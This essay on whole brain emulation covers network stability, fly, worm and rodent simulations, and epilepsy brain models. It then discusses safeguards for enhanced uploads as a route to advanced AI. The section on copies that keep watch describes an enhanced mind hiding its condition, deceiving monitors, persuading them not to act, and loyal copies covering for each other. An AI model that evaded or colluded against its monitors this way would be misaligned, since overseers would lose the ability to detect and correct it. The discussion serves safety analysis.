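An upload would fail if its neurons were too active or not active enough, even if it had a good simulated body and plenty of company. In a living brain, very low activity can mean a coma, and runaway activity can mean an epileptic seizure. Researchers can study this kind of stability directly because they already run simulated nervous systems, from a worm's few hundred neurons to networks about as large as a human brain.

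### How a larger network can become unstable

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, asked whether large systems are less stable than small ones. He had food webs in mind, but his mathematics applies equally to neurons. The model is

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *Jx*

where *x* lists how far each of *N* units is from its resting level, and *J* holds the strengths of the connections between them. The −*x* term makes each unit return to rest by itself. A share *C* of the possible connections exist, and their strengths are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*. In a large network, disturbances almost certainly die down if

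*σ*√(*NC*) < 1

and almost certainly grow if the left-hand side is more than 1.

The square root appears because each unit receives about *NC* connections, some positive and some negative. These partly cancel out, so their combined effect grows more slowly than their number. The connections multiply some patterns of activity by a number *λ* without otherwise changing them. Such a pattern changes at the rate *λ* − 1, so it grows if *λ* is more than 1. In a large random network, the values of *λ* (which can be complex numbers) fill a disc of radius *σ*√(*NC*). Allesina's *Lecture 4 Stability of large ecological communities* derives May's criterion from results of this kind.

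An engineer who enlarges a network without changing anything else can push it past the limit:

| *N* | *C* | *σ* | *σ*√(*NC*) | What a disturbance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.8 | Dies down |
| 1,500 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.98 | Dies down very slowly |
| 4,000 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.6 | Grows |
| 4,000 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.8 | Dies down |
| 4,000 | 0.025 | 0.08 | 0.8 | Dies down |

With 1,500 units the network is still stable, but its slowest pattern takes about 50 times as long to fade as a single unit would by itself. An upload's operators might therefore get some warning, because a network takes longer to settle after small disturbances as it nears the limit. In the unstable network past that limit, the fastest-growing pattern doubles every 23 milliseconds, assuming a neuron returns to rest in about 20 milliseconds.

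The last two rows show that an engineer can enlarge the network safely by halving the strength of the connections or by letting each unit keep the 100 connections it had before. Stability depends on how many inputs each unit has and how strong they are, so adding neurons does not have to make a network unstable.

Real brains break most of the model's assumptions. For example, their wiring is far from random. Allesina also covers networks in which the connection from A to B is correlated with the one from B to A. If that correlation is *ρ*, stability requires *σ*√(*NC*)(1 + *ρ*) to stay below 1. With *ρ* = −0.5, the value for the unstable network of 4,000 units falls to 0.8, which makes it stable. With *ρ* = +0.5, the value for the original network of 1,000 units rises to 1.2, which makes it unstable.

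The model is also linear, so unstable activity grows without limit. Real neurons have a maximum firing rate, so an unstable network would more likely settle into persistent irregular or rhythmic firing. The criterion only tests whether a system returns to a single resting state, but a thinking brain never stays in one.

### How brains keep activity in range

May's model assumes that positive and negative connections cancel out on average. If the average connection instead has a small positive strength *μ*, a disturbance that raises every unit's activity together grows when *μNC* is more than 1. With 1,000 units, *C* = 0.1 and *μ* = 0.02, *μNC* is 2, so activity runs away even though *σ*√(*NC*) is only 0.8. *μNC* rises in direct proportion to the number of units, reaching 8 with 4,000 units, so the same excess of excitation is more dangerous in a larger network.

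Brains prevent runaway activity by balancing excitation with inhibition. About four in five neurons in the cortex excite the neurons they connect to, and the rest inhibit them. For example, a neuron with 8,000 excitatory inputs that each add one unit of drive and 2,000 inhibitory inputs that each subtract four would receive a total of zero. If every inhibitory input became 10% weaker, the neuron would have 800 units of unopposed excitation. Drugs that block inhibition can cause seizures within minutes. The balance normally corrects itself because excitatory neurons also drive the inhibitory ones, so inhibition rises whenever excitation does.

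Synapses also adjust themselves, but much more slowly. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and her colleagues blocked inhibition in rat neurons growing in a dish. The neurons fired faster at first, but over about two days their excitatory synapses weakened and their firing returned almost to normal. When the researchers silenced the neurons instead, the synapses grew stronger. A neuron seems to scale its synapses up or down by a common factor, which would preserve the relative strengths that store what the brain has learned.

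This scaling could keep a growing brain stable, as halving *σ* does for the system in May's example. An accurate emulation would include it, but the adjustment would take two subjective days at any running speed, and a seizure can start in seconds. That is another reason to enlarge an upload gradually.

Most simulated nervous systems have fixed synapses, so their builders have to keep the activity in range by hand.

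### A worm and a silent fly brain

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of 136 of these neurons, connected to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The modellers checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings from real ones, and the simulated worm moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. The wiring alone did not produce lifelike activity, so the modellers had to adjust the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in living worms. BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons. It also lacks neuropeptides, signalling molecules whose effects can last for hours and which no worm simulation had yet included.

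Real worms do not need identical wiring, since up to 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. This is mildly encouraging for an upload whose scan contains mistakes. But each worm's nervous system had a lifetime to adjust to its own wiring, whereas scanning errors would appear all at once in a finished network.

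In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. A single number sets the strength of every synapse. The modellers tuned it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron for the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then compared 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming with experiments on real flies, and 91% were right.

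The fly model leaves out the direct electrical links between neurons and treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory ones. It also has no activity until someone stimulates it, so although it can show where signals spread, it can't show whether the constant background activity of a living brain would stay within a normal range. Zanichelli and colleagues list a fly brain with normal spontaneous activity among the things nobody had yet simulated.

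### Flies with bodies

Newer models add a simulated body and the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network of 172,433 neurons from the wiring of one female fly and kept Shiu's settings.

The simulated fly's smell circuit was silent until a weak signal from the smell receptors switched it on, and it stayed on after the signal stopped. About 67% of its Kenyon cells, which help flies learn about odours, kept firing. In a real fly, only 5–10% of them respond to an odour. The circuit stayed on because two groups of neurons kept exciting each other in a loop. When Minnick and colleagues cut one class of connections in the loop to 15% of its original strength, the circuit followed its input again, and a typical odour activated 6.8% of the Kenyon cells.

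They also silenced different types of neuron in the loop, and found that silencing several types together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Adding up the separate effects of the three largest types predicted that 46% of Kenyon cells would stay active with all three silenced, but in the simulation 25% did. Yudkowsky feared this kind of interaction from making several modifications to an upload at once.

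Circuits that work in a silent network can also fail when background activity is added. Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron random input as a crude substitute for the activity of a living brain. With only two random signals a second, sugar no longer reliably activated the neuron for the mouthparts. At 20 a second, the only tested pathway that still worked was a command that makes the fly groom itself.

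In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) simulated two networks, one based on the same female fly's wiring and one on a male's. The male network has about 2.8 times as many synapses per neuron. Muñoz Arias set each network's synaptic strength to the highest value at which it still responded selectively to sugar, and this value was about a third lower for the male network. May's criterion predicts a difference in this direction, since units with more connections need weaker ones for the network to stay stable.

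In the female network, odours triggered self-sustaining activity in about 7,900 neurons. Muñoz Arias prevented this with two corrections. The first changed a neuron from excitatory to inhibitory, because the data had no prediction of its chemical signal and the model's default was wrong. The second removed about 354,000 chemical synapses, less than 1% of the network's total, from neurons that in real flies excite their partners largely through electrical links. An upload's network might be just as sensitive to small errors in certain places, and a human brain has far more places where they could occur.

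Both networks produced working reflexes in a body. When Muñoz Arias pushed a leg joint, the leg resisted, and this reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different kinds of simulated muscle and motor. But neither network could hold the body up or walk on six legs. In free flight, the fly tipped over within a quarter of a second. Its rotation sensors triggered signals that opposed a roll, but those signals did not correct a disturbance when they controlled the wings. Stability includes recovering from a disturbance, and here every local response could be correct without the fly recovering. Muñoz Arias had to add a separately trained flight controller, which the network could then steer.

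Added controllers can also make a network look more capable than it is. In Minnick and colleagues' study, the simulated fly found 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, while a fly with shuffled wiring found 18%. Muñoz Arias rebuilt their system and found a similar gap, although the intact fly found only 71%. The system included a hand-written rule that turned the fly towards stronger odours, and without it the intact fly did no better than a random walk. The network mainly supplied the rule with a single number for how attractive the odour was. When Muñoz Arias held that number constant, flies with shuffled or damaged networks navigated as well as the intact one. Similarly, software that smoothed an upload's speech and steadied its simulated hands could hide a breakdown in the network itself.

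Some researchers avoid these problems by training their models. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's wiring into a controller for a simulated body. Training such a controller can produce good movement, but it can also compensate for mistakes in the wiring, so good movement is weaker evidence that the copied network was stable before training.

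### Rat, mouse and human-scale simulations

In 2015 the Swiss Blue Brain Project simulated about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team recorded the shapes and electrical behaviour of sample neurons and used statistical rules to fill in the wiring. It also gave the neurons a steady input to replace signals from the rest of the brain.

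The simulated tissue's behaviour changed abruptly with the calcium level in the fluid around the neurons. Calcium makes a synapse more likely to release its chemical signal. At the level common in laboratory dishes, large groups of neurons fired together in bursts. With the same wiring but somewhat less calcium, closer to the level in a living brain, the neurons fired irregularly and much more independently. This matters for uploading because chemical fixation does not preserve the living brain's calcium level, so someone would have to estimate it. Near the transition, a small error could put a correctly wired upload into the wrong pattern of activity.

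Ten years later, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications used the Fugaku supercomputer to run a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They built it from general data on mouse brains rather than from one mouse's complete wiring, so it had no biological original to match.

The human-scale simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues describe use much simpler neurons. Without a human wiring diagram, modellers have to choose the connections and their strengths, and they can choose values that keep the activity in range. A stable simulation of this kind shows that a network as large as a human brain can be stable, but not whether a copy of a person's actual wiring would be.

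### Models of individual people with epilepsy

Epilepsy is the clearest case of activity leaving its normal range in a human brain, and researchers have modelled the brains of individual patients with the condition. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reports that drugs fail to control seizures in almost a third of patients. Surgeons can sometimes remove the part of the brain where the seizures start, but they have to find it first. *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, from the European brain research organisation EBRAINS, reports that about 40% of drug-resistant patients still have seizures after surgery, a figure that has barely improved in 50 years.

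The Virtual Epileptic Patient is a brain model meant to help surgeons decide where to operate on people with epilepsy. EBRAINS's *Virtual Brain Twins* explains that researchers build it from a patient's brain scans and recordings from electrodes on the scalp and inside the brain. They represent each brain region with a set of equations called the Epileptor, which has a setting for the region's excitability. A region set above a threshold starts seizures by itself, while other regions have seizures only when one spreads to them. Researchers adjust these settings until the simulated seizures start and spread as the patient's do, and the most excitable regions become candidates for surgery.

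EBRAINS's *Thirty New Personalised 'Virtual Brain Twins' Offer Ground Truth for Epilepsy Research* reports that personalised brain models reproduced patients' seizure recordings more accurately than randomised models did. Since the researchers had tuned the personalised models to behave like those patients, a good match is less impressive than a correct prediction would be. At a 2025 meeting, one of the developers described a patient whose model indicated that a smaller operation could have stopped the seizures, but nobody can check this because the surgeon had already removed the tissue.

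The EPINOV trial should provide much better evidence. According to its registry entry on trials.co, the plan was to randomly assign 356 patients to two groups. The Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes explains that doctors treating one group receive a report from each patient's model before they decide how to operate. The main outcome is how many patients become seizure-free. Viktor Jirsa, EBRAINS's chief science officer, told MedicalExpo e-Magazine that the treatments were complete but that patients must go a year without seizures to count as seizure-free. EBRAINS expected the evaluation to finish by late 2026, with the analysis to follow, so there are no outcome figures yet.

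Even then, the trial could miss a modest benefit. If the groups are equal in size and 60% of patients become seizure-free with ordinary planning, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to about 74%, but it would probably not detect a rise to 65%. The trial is also open label, so patients and doctors know who is in which group, which could influence how they report seizures.

These models are simulations rather than emulations, and they have no memories and cannot think. Still, they suggest how an enhancement could cause epilepsy in an upload whose original never had it. A region just below the threshold for seizures might be harmless in the original brain, but extra connections could push it past that threshold.

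### Normal activity in a disturbed mind

A person can be mentally ill while their brain activity stays within the normal range. For example, a woman convinced that her neighbours are poisoning her may have neurons that fire at ordinary rates. The animal models can show whether activity in a copied network stops, gets stuck or grows out of control, but they contain nothing that corresponds to a mood or a false belief. Zanichelli and colleagues say in their preface that they do not address consciousness or whether an emulation would preserve a personality.

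The models also cover very short periods, while a depressive episode lasts for weeks or months. Zanichelli and colleagues describe artificial neural networks that learned from recordings of 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to roughly two minutes would require recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

Fruit flies might offer a first test of something closer to temperament. Genetically identical flies have individual habits, such as a preference for turning left, that persist for days. Isolation can make flies more aggressive and disrupt their sleep. Researchers could record how a fly behaves alone and with other flies, map its brain after death, and see whether an emulation kept the same habits and reacted to isolation the same way. The emulation would first need to include brain chemistry and lasting changes in synapses, which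 today's fly models mostly leave out.

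## Scenarios and safeguards for uploaded minds

People have mostly relied on scenarios for questions that simulations of flies can't settle, such as how a human upload would bear thirty years of office work. They start from assumptions about technology and human nature and work out what would follow. A scenario is only as strong as its assumptions, and even if each one is plausible, they can be unlikely to all be true. If a scenario depends on four independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%.

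Much of the writing on uploads draws on Robin Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, published in the magazine Extropy. Hanson assumes that computers will be powerful enough to run a human brain before anyone knows how to design AI of human ability. He also assumes that engineers will be able to copy a brain without understanding it, as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how the software works.

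That order of events now looks doubtful. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, call progress towards detailed human emulations modest compared with progress in AI. In their scenario, set in 2080, emulation catches up only after governments have banned AI models above a certain size. If AI comes first, employers will have little reason to hire uploads and most of Hanson's economics won't apply, though his ideas about how a mind might age inside a computer could still be right.

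### Uploads as a route to advanced AI

Some people see uploads as a safer route to advanced AI because a human mind already has human values. An AI designer has to work out how to make a new system care about the right things, while an upload of a kind woman would start out kind. Her operators could enhance her and ask her to help design safer machines. But if she became paranoid or manic in the process, she would be a poor judge of which machines to trust.

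In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom calls this approach "augmentation", which means starting with a mind whose motives are acceptable and making it more intelligent. He worries that the process could corrupt a trustworthy mind. For example, a man may be honest partly because he can't keep track of many lies at once. If his upload had ten times his working memory, lying would be easy, and its honesty would depend on whether he had other reasons to be honest.

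An upload can be corrupted without being mentally ill, but corruption and illness create the same problem for its operators, who trust the upload because of its record of good behaviour from before it changed. Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019) describes a workshop where Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, suggested that some very capable emulations might not be quite human. He asked what would happen if an emulation could gain an advantage by giving up part of its humanity.

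According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, he thinks emulation would probably make the first transition to machine intelligence less dangerous. But a second transition, from emulations to other kinds of AI, might follow, and he is unsure whether the total risk would be lower.

### Hanson's working copies

In the Extropy essay, Hanson predicts that an upload with no connection to the world would probably "go crazy or attempt suicide". He expects the same of most early models that get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. But he thinks even crude eyes and fingers could make an upload's life worth living, and that fast uploads might not feel alienated if they lived among familiar-looking trees and houses, under an artificial sun that rose and set at their own speed.

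Once uploading works, copying changes the labour market. Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who considers copying herself. The copy would have to borrow money for its hardware, but it could start work at once. If she thinks its life would be worth living on the wages left after loan payments, she makes the copy, and then perhaps another. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so wages fall to the lowest amount that she, or some equally capable upload, will accept. A few willing people are enough to cause this, and Hanson suggests that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might end up doing almost every job.

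Hanson also expects uploads to deteriorate with age. After a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, they might go mad in some unknown way or just become worse at learning. Employers would therefore train young copies and keep backups made before that age. In his 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, he again expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so employers choose stable people and restart younger copies. Bradley and Saad cite the book when their fictional emulation, Emma, declines after about a hundred subjective years. Nobody has lived for several hundred years, and people who live past a hundred have aging brains, so they can't show how a mind of that age would do on a computer.

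### Would the best workers be well?

Contented people are often good workers, so an employer who copied the most productive people might also choose happy ones without trying. The size of this effect depends on how strongly productivity and well-being are correlated. Suppose both follow a bell curve among a million candidates, and the employer copies only the most productive one, who would typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in productivity. The correlations below are invented.

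| Correlation between productivity and well-being | Expected well-being of the chosen person, in standard deviations | Chance that the chosen person is less happy than average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1.5 | 6% |
| 0.1 | +0.5 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.1 | −0.5 | 69% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the choice would probably turn out well. But an employer's thousand copies of one person would all start with the same temperament, whereas a thousand hires would have a mixture. In some jobs the correlation might even be negative. For example, an anxious proofreader who checks every page three times may catch more mistakes than a relaxed one. Bostrom raises the same issue in *Superintelligence* when he asks whether maximally efficient work would be fun.

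Employers would also see only part of an upload's life. In Bradley and Saad's example, Emma's makers find that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. They can restart her in that state as often as they like. A copy that works for only a few days doesn't need to be able to recover from a bad week. If employers replaced every copy after twenty subjective years, they would have no reason to avoid people who would break down in the thirtieth. They would select for good performance over a short period rather than for stability.

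Hanson's selection criteria are only partly reassuring. He expects the winners to be capable people who value life even when it is hard, which suggests some resilience, although a person can want to go on living while miserable. He also expects investors to look for people with extreme and "pliable" values. An upload with pliable values might adapt well to a strange new life, but also to conditions it would be right to refuse.

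### Choosing whom to upload first

If one person might become millions of workers, it makes sense to choose that person carefully. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes that the first upload come from a compassionate volunteer, aged 21 to 65, who has no mental disorder and has long been happy with life. It would exclude anyone with a significant brain injury, dementia or a conviction for violent crime, and anyone diagnosed with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or certain personality disorders.

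Feygin and colleagues base their procedure partly on how astronauts are selected. Applicants first describe their health and write a short essay on why they want to be uploaded. Those who remain take personality tests, which would be rather long and tedious to put off people who aren't serious. The finalists then live with one another and the research team for as long as the project can afford, so that the researchers can see how they normally behave and the applicants have time to change their minds. If possible, the project would upload several people, so that they would have company in the same unusual situation.

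Screening applicants should remove some of the risk, since an upload would inherit its original's propensity to mental disorder, but screening would not find everyone at risk. Suppose that 20 of 100 healthy applicants would later become ill, and that screening removes 12 of them and wrongly removes 16 of the other 80. Of the 72 who remain, 8 would still become ill. The risk has fallen from 20% to 11%, but if the project chooses one of those 8, every copy will have the same propensity.

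Age involves a trade-off. A calm woman of 60 has a much longer record of calm behavior than a calm man of 22, who hasn't yet passed the ages at which many serious disorders begin. But if Hanson is right that minds lose flexibility, she would have less of it left. All of this evidence comes from life in a human body, so it may not predict how either of them would cope without one.

The project might also have no living applicants to observe. Hanson suggests in the Extropy essay that if permission to dissect their brains were easier to get, many early uploads could be cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope of revival. Researchers could read such a patient's medical records but could not live with the patient for a year.

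### Testing the copy against the original

Once an upload is running, its operators can check whether it matches the person they chose. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose tests at two levels. Some would measure network activity, such as how often neurons fire and how synchronised their firing is. Others would assess the person, using standard tests of memory, planning, movement and language, and questions about private memories.

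An upload's test profile should match the original person's, so if a dyslexic person's upload suddenly read well, it would have failed the test. Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first full set of tests directly after uploading, because they expect leaving a body behind to change people's personalities and goals over time. Early testing would help to distinguish faults in the emulation from these later changes.

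Some faults should be easy to find. A simulation advances in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons can fire together when they shouldn't. Operators can check for this by running the same network with shorter steps and seeing whether the synchrony disappears.

Personal tests are harder to interpret, since people's scores vary from day to day. If there were 100 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a mismatch, even a perfect copy would fail about five on average and have less than a 1% chance of passing them all. To measure how much their scores normally vary, the original should take the tests several times before the scan, since they can't be retested if the scan destroys the brain.

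Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". One danger is that operators might later lower the emulation's quality to save money. They describe how operators could replace one type of model neuron with a cheaper version while the upload was running, even in just one region of the brain. They warn that cheap emulations could make people prone to mental disorders, including new ones. Good test results for the detailed version would be weak evidence about the cheaper one.

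Enhancement causes a deeper problem because an enhanced upload is supposed to differ from its original. If it solves puzzles faster and takes less interest in its friends, tests will detect both changes but can't show whether the loss of interest is damage, a side effect of new abilities or a change of mind.

### Returning to a saved copy

If something went wrong, operators could also restore the upload to an earlier saved state, which would be more thorough than any treatment available for a biological brain.

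Suppose an enhancement causes a disturbance that takes ten subjective years to appear. At 1,000 times brain speed, ten years take about 3.7 days. If the operators start the enhanced upload on Monday morning, they will see the problem by Friday morning and can restore the copy from Monday, having lost less than a week themselves. But someone has lived through those ten years, perhaps with growing distress for several of them, and restoring the older copy doesn't change that.

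One run would often not be enough. If the enhancement made one upload in ten ill, the operators would need to run 29 copies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The test would still take only 3.7 days, but the copies would live 290 years between them, and on average about three would become ill. To detect a risk of one in a hundred, the operators would need 299 copies and nearly 3,000 years of life. The copies would also need different experiences, because identical copies in identical conditions could behave the same way.

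More frequent saves would help only if the operators knew which copies were healthy. They could save the upload once a subjective month, or every 44 minutes of clock time, and have 120 copies after ten subjective years. The copy from year five might seem well but already be on course to break down in year ten. To find out, the operators would have to run it for another five subjective years.

Restoring an upload to an earlier state also leaves the cause of its breakdown in place. An upload that broke down because it was lonely will probably break down again if it returns to the same lonely job. The power to restore a mind can also be abused. AISafety.info points out that someone who can reset an emulation to any earlier state could interrogate or torture it again and again. An interrogator could try a new approach each time on a victim who remembered none of the earlier attempts.

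### Enhancement in small steps

If sudden changes are dangerous, operators could make small ones and wait after each. Bradley and Saad describe such a policy, "incremental scaling", in which Emma's abilities rise gradually and her makers reverse any gain that exceeds the limit for that stage.

Suppose operators want to multiply an upload's working memory by ten in steps of 10%, which takes 25 steps because the increases compound. If they wait ten subjective years after each step in case problems appear, the process takes 250 subjective years, or about three months of clock time at 1,000 times brain speed. By then the upload would have reached the age at which Hanson thought uploads might start to go mad, so a breakdown near the end could come from either enhancement or old age. The operators could remove the effect of age by applying all the tested changes to a younger copy, but that would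 be the sudden enhancement they were trying to avoid.

A rival that waited only one year after each step would finish in nine days. It would miss problems that took longer than a year to appear, unless a later step happened to expose them, and its customers might not know that.

Small changes can also add up to a large one without anyone noticing. If each new version of the upload is less cautious than the last by a fifth of a standard deviation, nobody may notice the difference. After 25 versions, the upload would be five standard deviations less cautious, enough to turn a careful person into one of the most reckless people alive. The operators should therefore compare every version with the original as well as with the version just before it.

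The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has asked how fast a mind can grow and still count as a continuation of itself. People normally regard a woman of forty as a continuation of the girl she was at ten, although she knows and understands far more. She changed slowly enough to revise her picture of herself along the way, and at every stage she could remember and understand who she had recently been. An upload that gained as much in one afternoon might remember how it was that morning, but find its earlier habits puzzling and not recognize that self as its own.

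On this view, growth should be slow relative to how quickly a mind can absorb it, measured in subjective time. Thirty years of growth in eleven days might be acceptable for an upload running at 1,000 times brain speed, provided it experienced all thirty years. But Goertzel's question is mainly about identity, and slow growth would not guarantee stability, since a person can gradually become an alcoholic and remain the same person throughout.

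Whether the enhanced upload is a continuation of the volunteer or in effect a new mind still matters for safety, because it affects what the comparison with the biological original can show. If the upload is a continuation, her long record of coping with trouble is some evidence about how it will cope; otherwise, the record is someone else's. According to Wiley, Goertzel said at the 2019 workshop that emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and that engineered AI should be a better approach.

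### Copies that keep watch

Another safeguard is to leave one copy unenhanced and ask it to watch the others. It would share their memories up to the moment of copying, so it might notice changes a stranger would miss, such as a joke the original would never have made. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests a similar organisation of emulations, in which less enhanced members supervise more enhanced ones. *Superintelligence 22*, from the same reading group, notes that Hanson also favours designing good institutions, but as an alternative to worrying about an AI's values.

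If the monitor ran at normal speed and checked once a day on an enhanced copy running 1,000 times faster, the copy would live 2.7 years between checks. If the monitor ran at the copy's speed, it would age just as much, and after a few subjective decades neither would be much like the person who was scanned. Hanson expects a copy in a very large family to try hard to differ from the others, which would make it an even worse standard of comparison.

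Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If three independent observers each have a 20% chance of missing the signs of mania, the chance that all three miss them is 0.8%. Three copies of one person could all miss them for the same reason, perhaps because the original always mistook mania for enthusiasm. Any project that uses copies as monitors should therefore add observers with different backgrounds.

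The enhanced upload might also hide its condition. Hanson points out in the Extropy essay that uploads could have more conscious control over their faces than people do, and so give fewer signs of deception. He expects some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. A copy acting as monitor might therefore keep quiet about a sick copy out of loyalty, or report a healthy one out of hostility. An enhanced copy might also persuade its monitor not to act. Operators could reduce that last risk by letting the monitor pause the other copy without having to win an argument first.

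### The people inside the tests

Most of these safeguards detect harm only after somebody has suffered it. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging how researchers treat emulated animals. As BioEdge reports, he thinks researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as its original and treat it accordingly. In his example, given in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, the same cruel impulse is present when someone pinches an emulated mouse's simulated tail. By the same reasoning, researchers who wouldn't risk giving a volunteer ten years of depression to test a drug shouldn't take that risk with her upload.

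A volunteer could agree to the risk, but nobody can ask an emulation for consent before it exists. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares emulations to very small children because they depend on others for their survival. Unlike children, they could have adult minds and remain dependent for as long as they existed. Plane passengers also depend on others for their survival, but they agree to it beforehand. The objection about consent is weaker if the upload is the same person as the volunteer. In that case, Chomanski says, people could arrange protection for their emulated lives before the procedure.

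Bradley and Saad argue that consent given at one time may not last, using the example of Emma, whose mind changes drastically during training. Suppose an upload agrees before being enhanced to let its operators restore an earlier copy if it becomes manic. Six subjective months after the enhancement, it feels wonderful, denies that it is ill and withdraws its consent. If the operators accept this, the safeguard fails in the kind of case it was meant for. If they restore the earlier copy anyway, they may be erasing a healthy person who has changed their mind.

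Selection could also make consent less meaningful. Hanson expects evolution to favour uploads that care no more about losing their experiences since the last copy than people care about forgetting a party where they were drunk. Such an upload might readily agree to any number of deletions. But if a company had chosen it from thousands of candidates because it would agree, its agreement would be weaker evidence that the deletions were harmless.

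Operators would have to distress an upload to see whether it recovers. Emma's makers put her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to check that her goals stay the same, and adjust her until they mostly do. They also deceive her, because she might behave differently if she knew she was being tested. Operators testing for mental illness would have a similar reason to lie, because an upload that expected to be deleted if it seemed depressed would try to seem cheerful. They might get more honest answers by promising not to delete it.

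Bradley and Saad reject the idea that Emma's makers could make up for this treatment by giving her pleasure afterwards. Compensation doesn't cancel a wrong, and a happy life for the final version does nothing for the earlier versions that suffered and no longer exist. The makers could watch for brain states that indicate pain in humans, but a heavily modified mind may enter states that no human brain has entered, and might even suffer in ways that people can't imagine.

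Deleting an uploaded mind may not kill anyone if an identical copy survives and the two have only just separated. But a copy that has lived separately for ten years has memories and perhaps friendships that no other copy has, and Bradley and Saad argue that deleting it destroys a distinct person. They add that keeping backups reduces the number of deaths but may create more people in the same troubling conditions, and that someone still has to make sure nobody eventually destroys the backups.

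Rules could prevent some of these wrongs, but Chomanski doubts that officials would enforce them reliably. He finds little solid evidence that ethics boards protect human research subjects well. He would rather have emulations earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them, so that they could leave a bad agency. But a psychotic upload might be unable to choose an agency, or might dismiss a good one as part of a plot. Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on behalf of emulated animals, which can't sign contracts. Uploads too ill to look after themselves could have the same protection.

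Companies might object that a less scrupulous rival will get there first if they slow down. Bradley and Saad reply that this excuse is self-fulfilling, because every company that acts on it gives the others a reason to do the same.

Some changes would make the tests less cruel. The operators could stop at the first sign of lasting distress instead of waiting for a full breakdown, although they would learn less about how the disturbance develops. They could also pause a sick copy instead of deleting it. The copy would feel nothing while paused, and the operators could store it until someone knew how to treat the illness. This would save the copy only if somebody kept paying for the storage and eventually restarted it.
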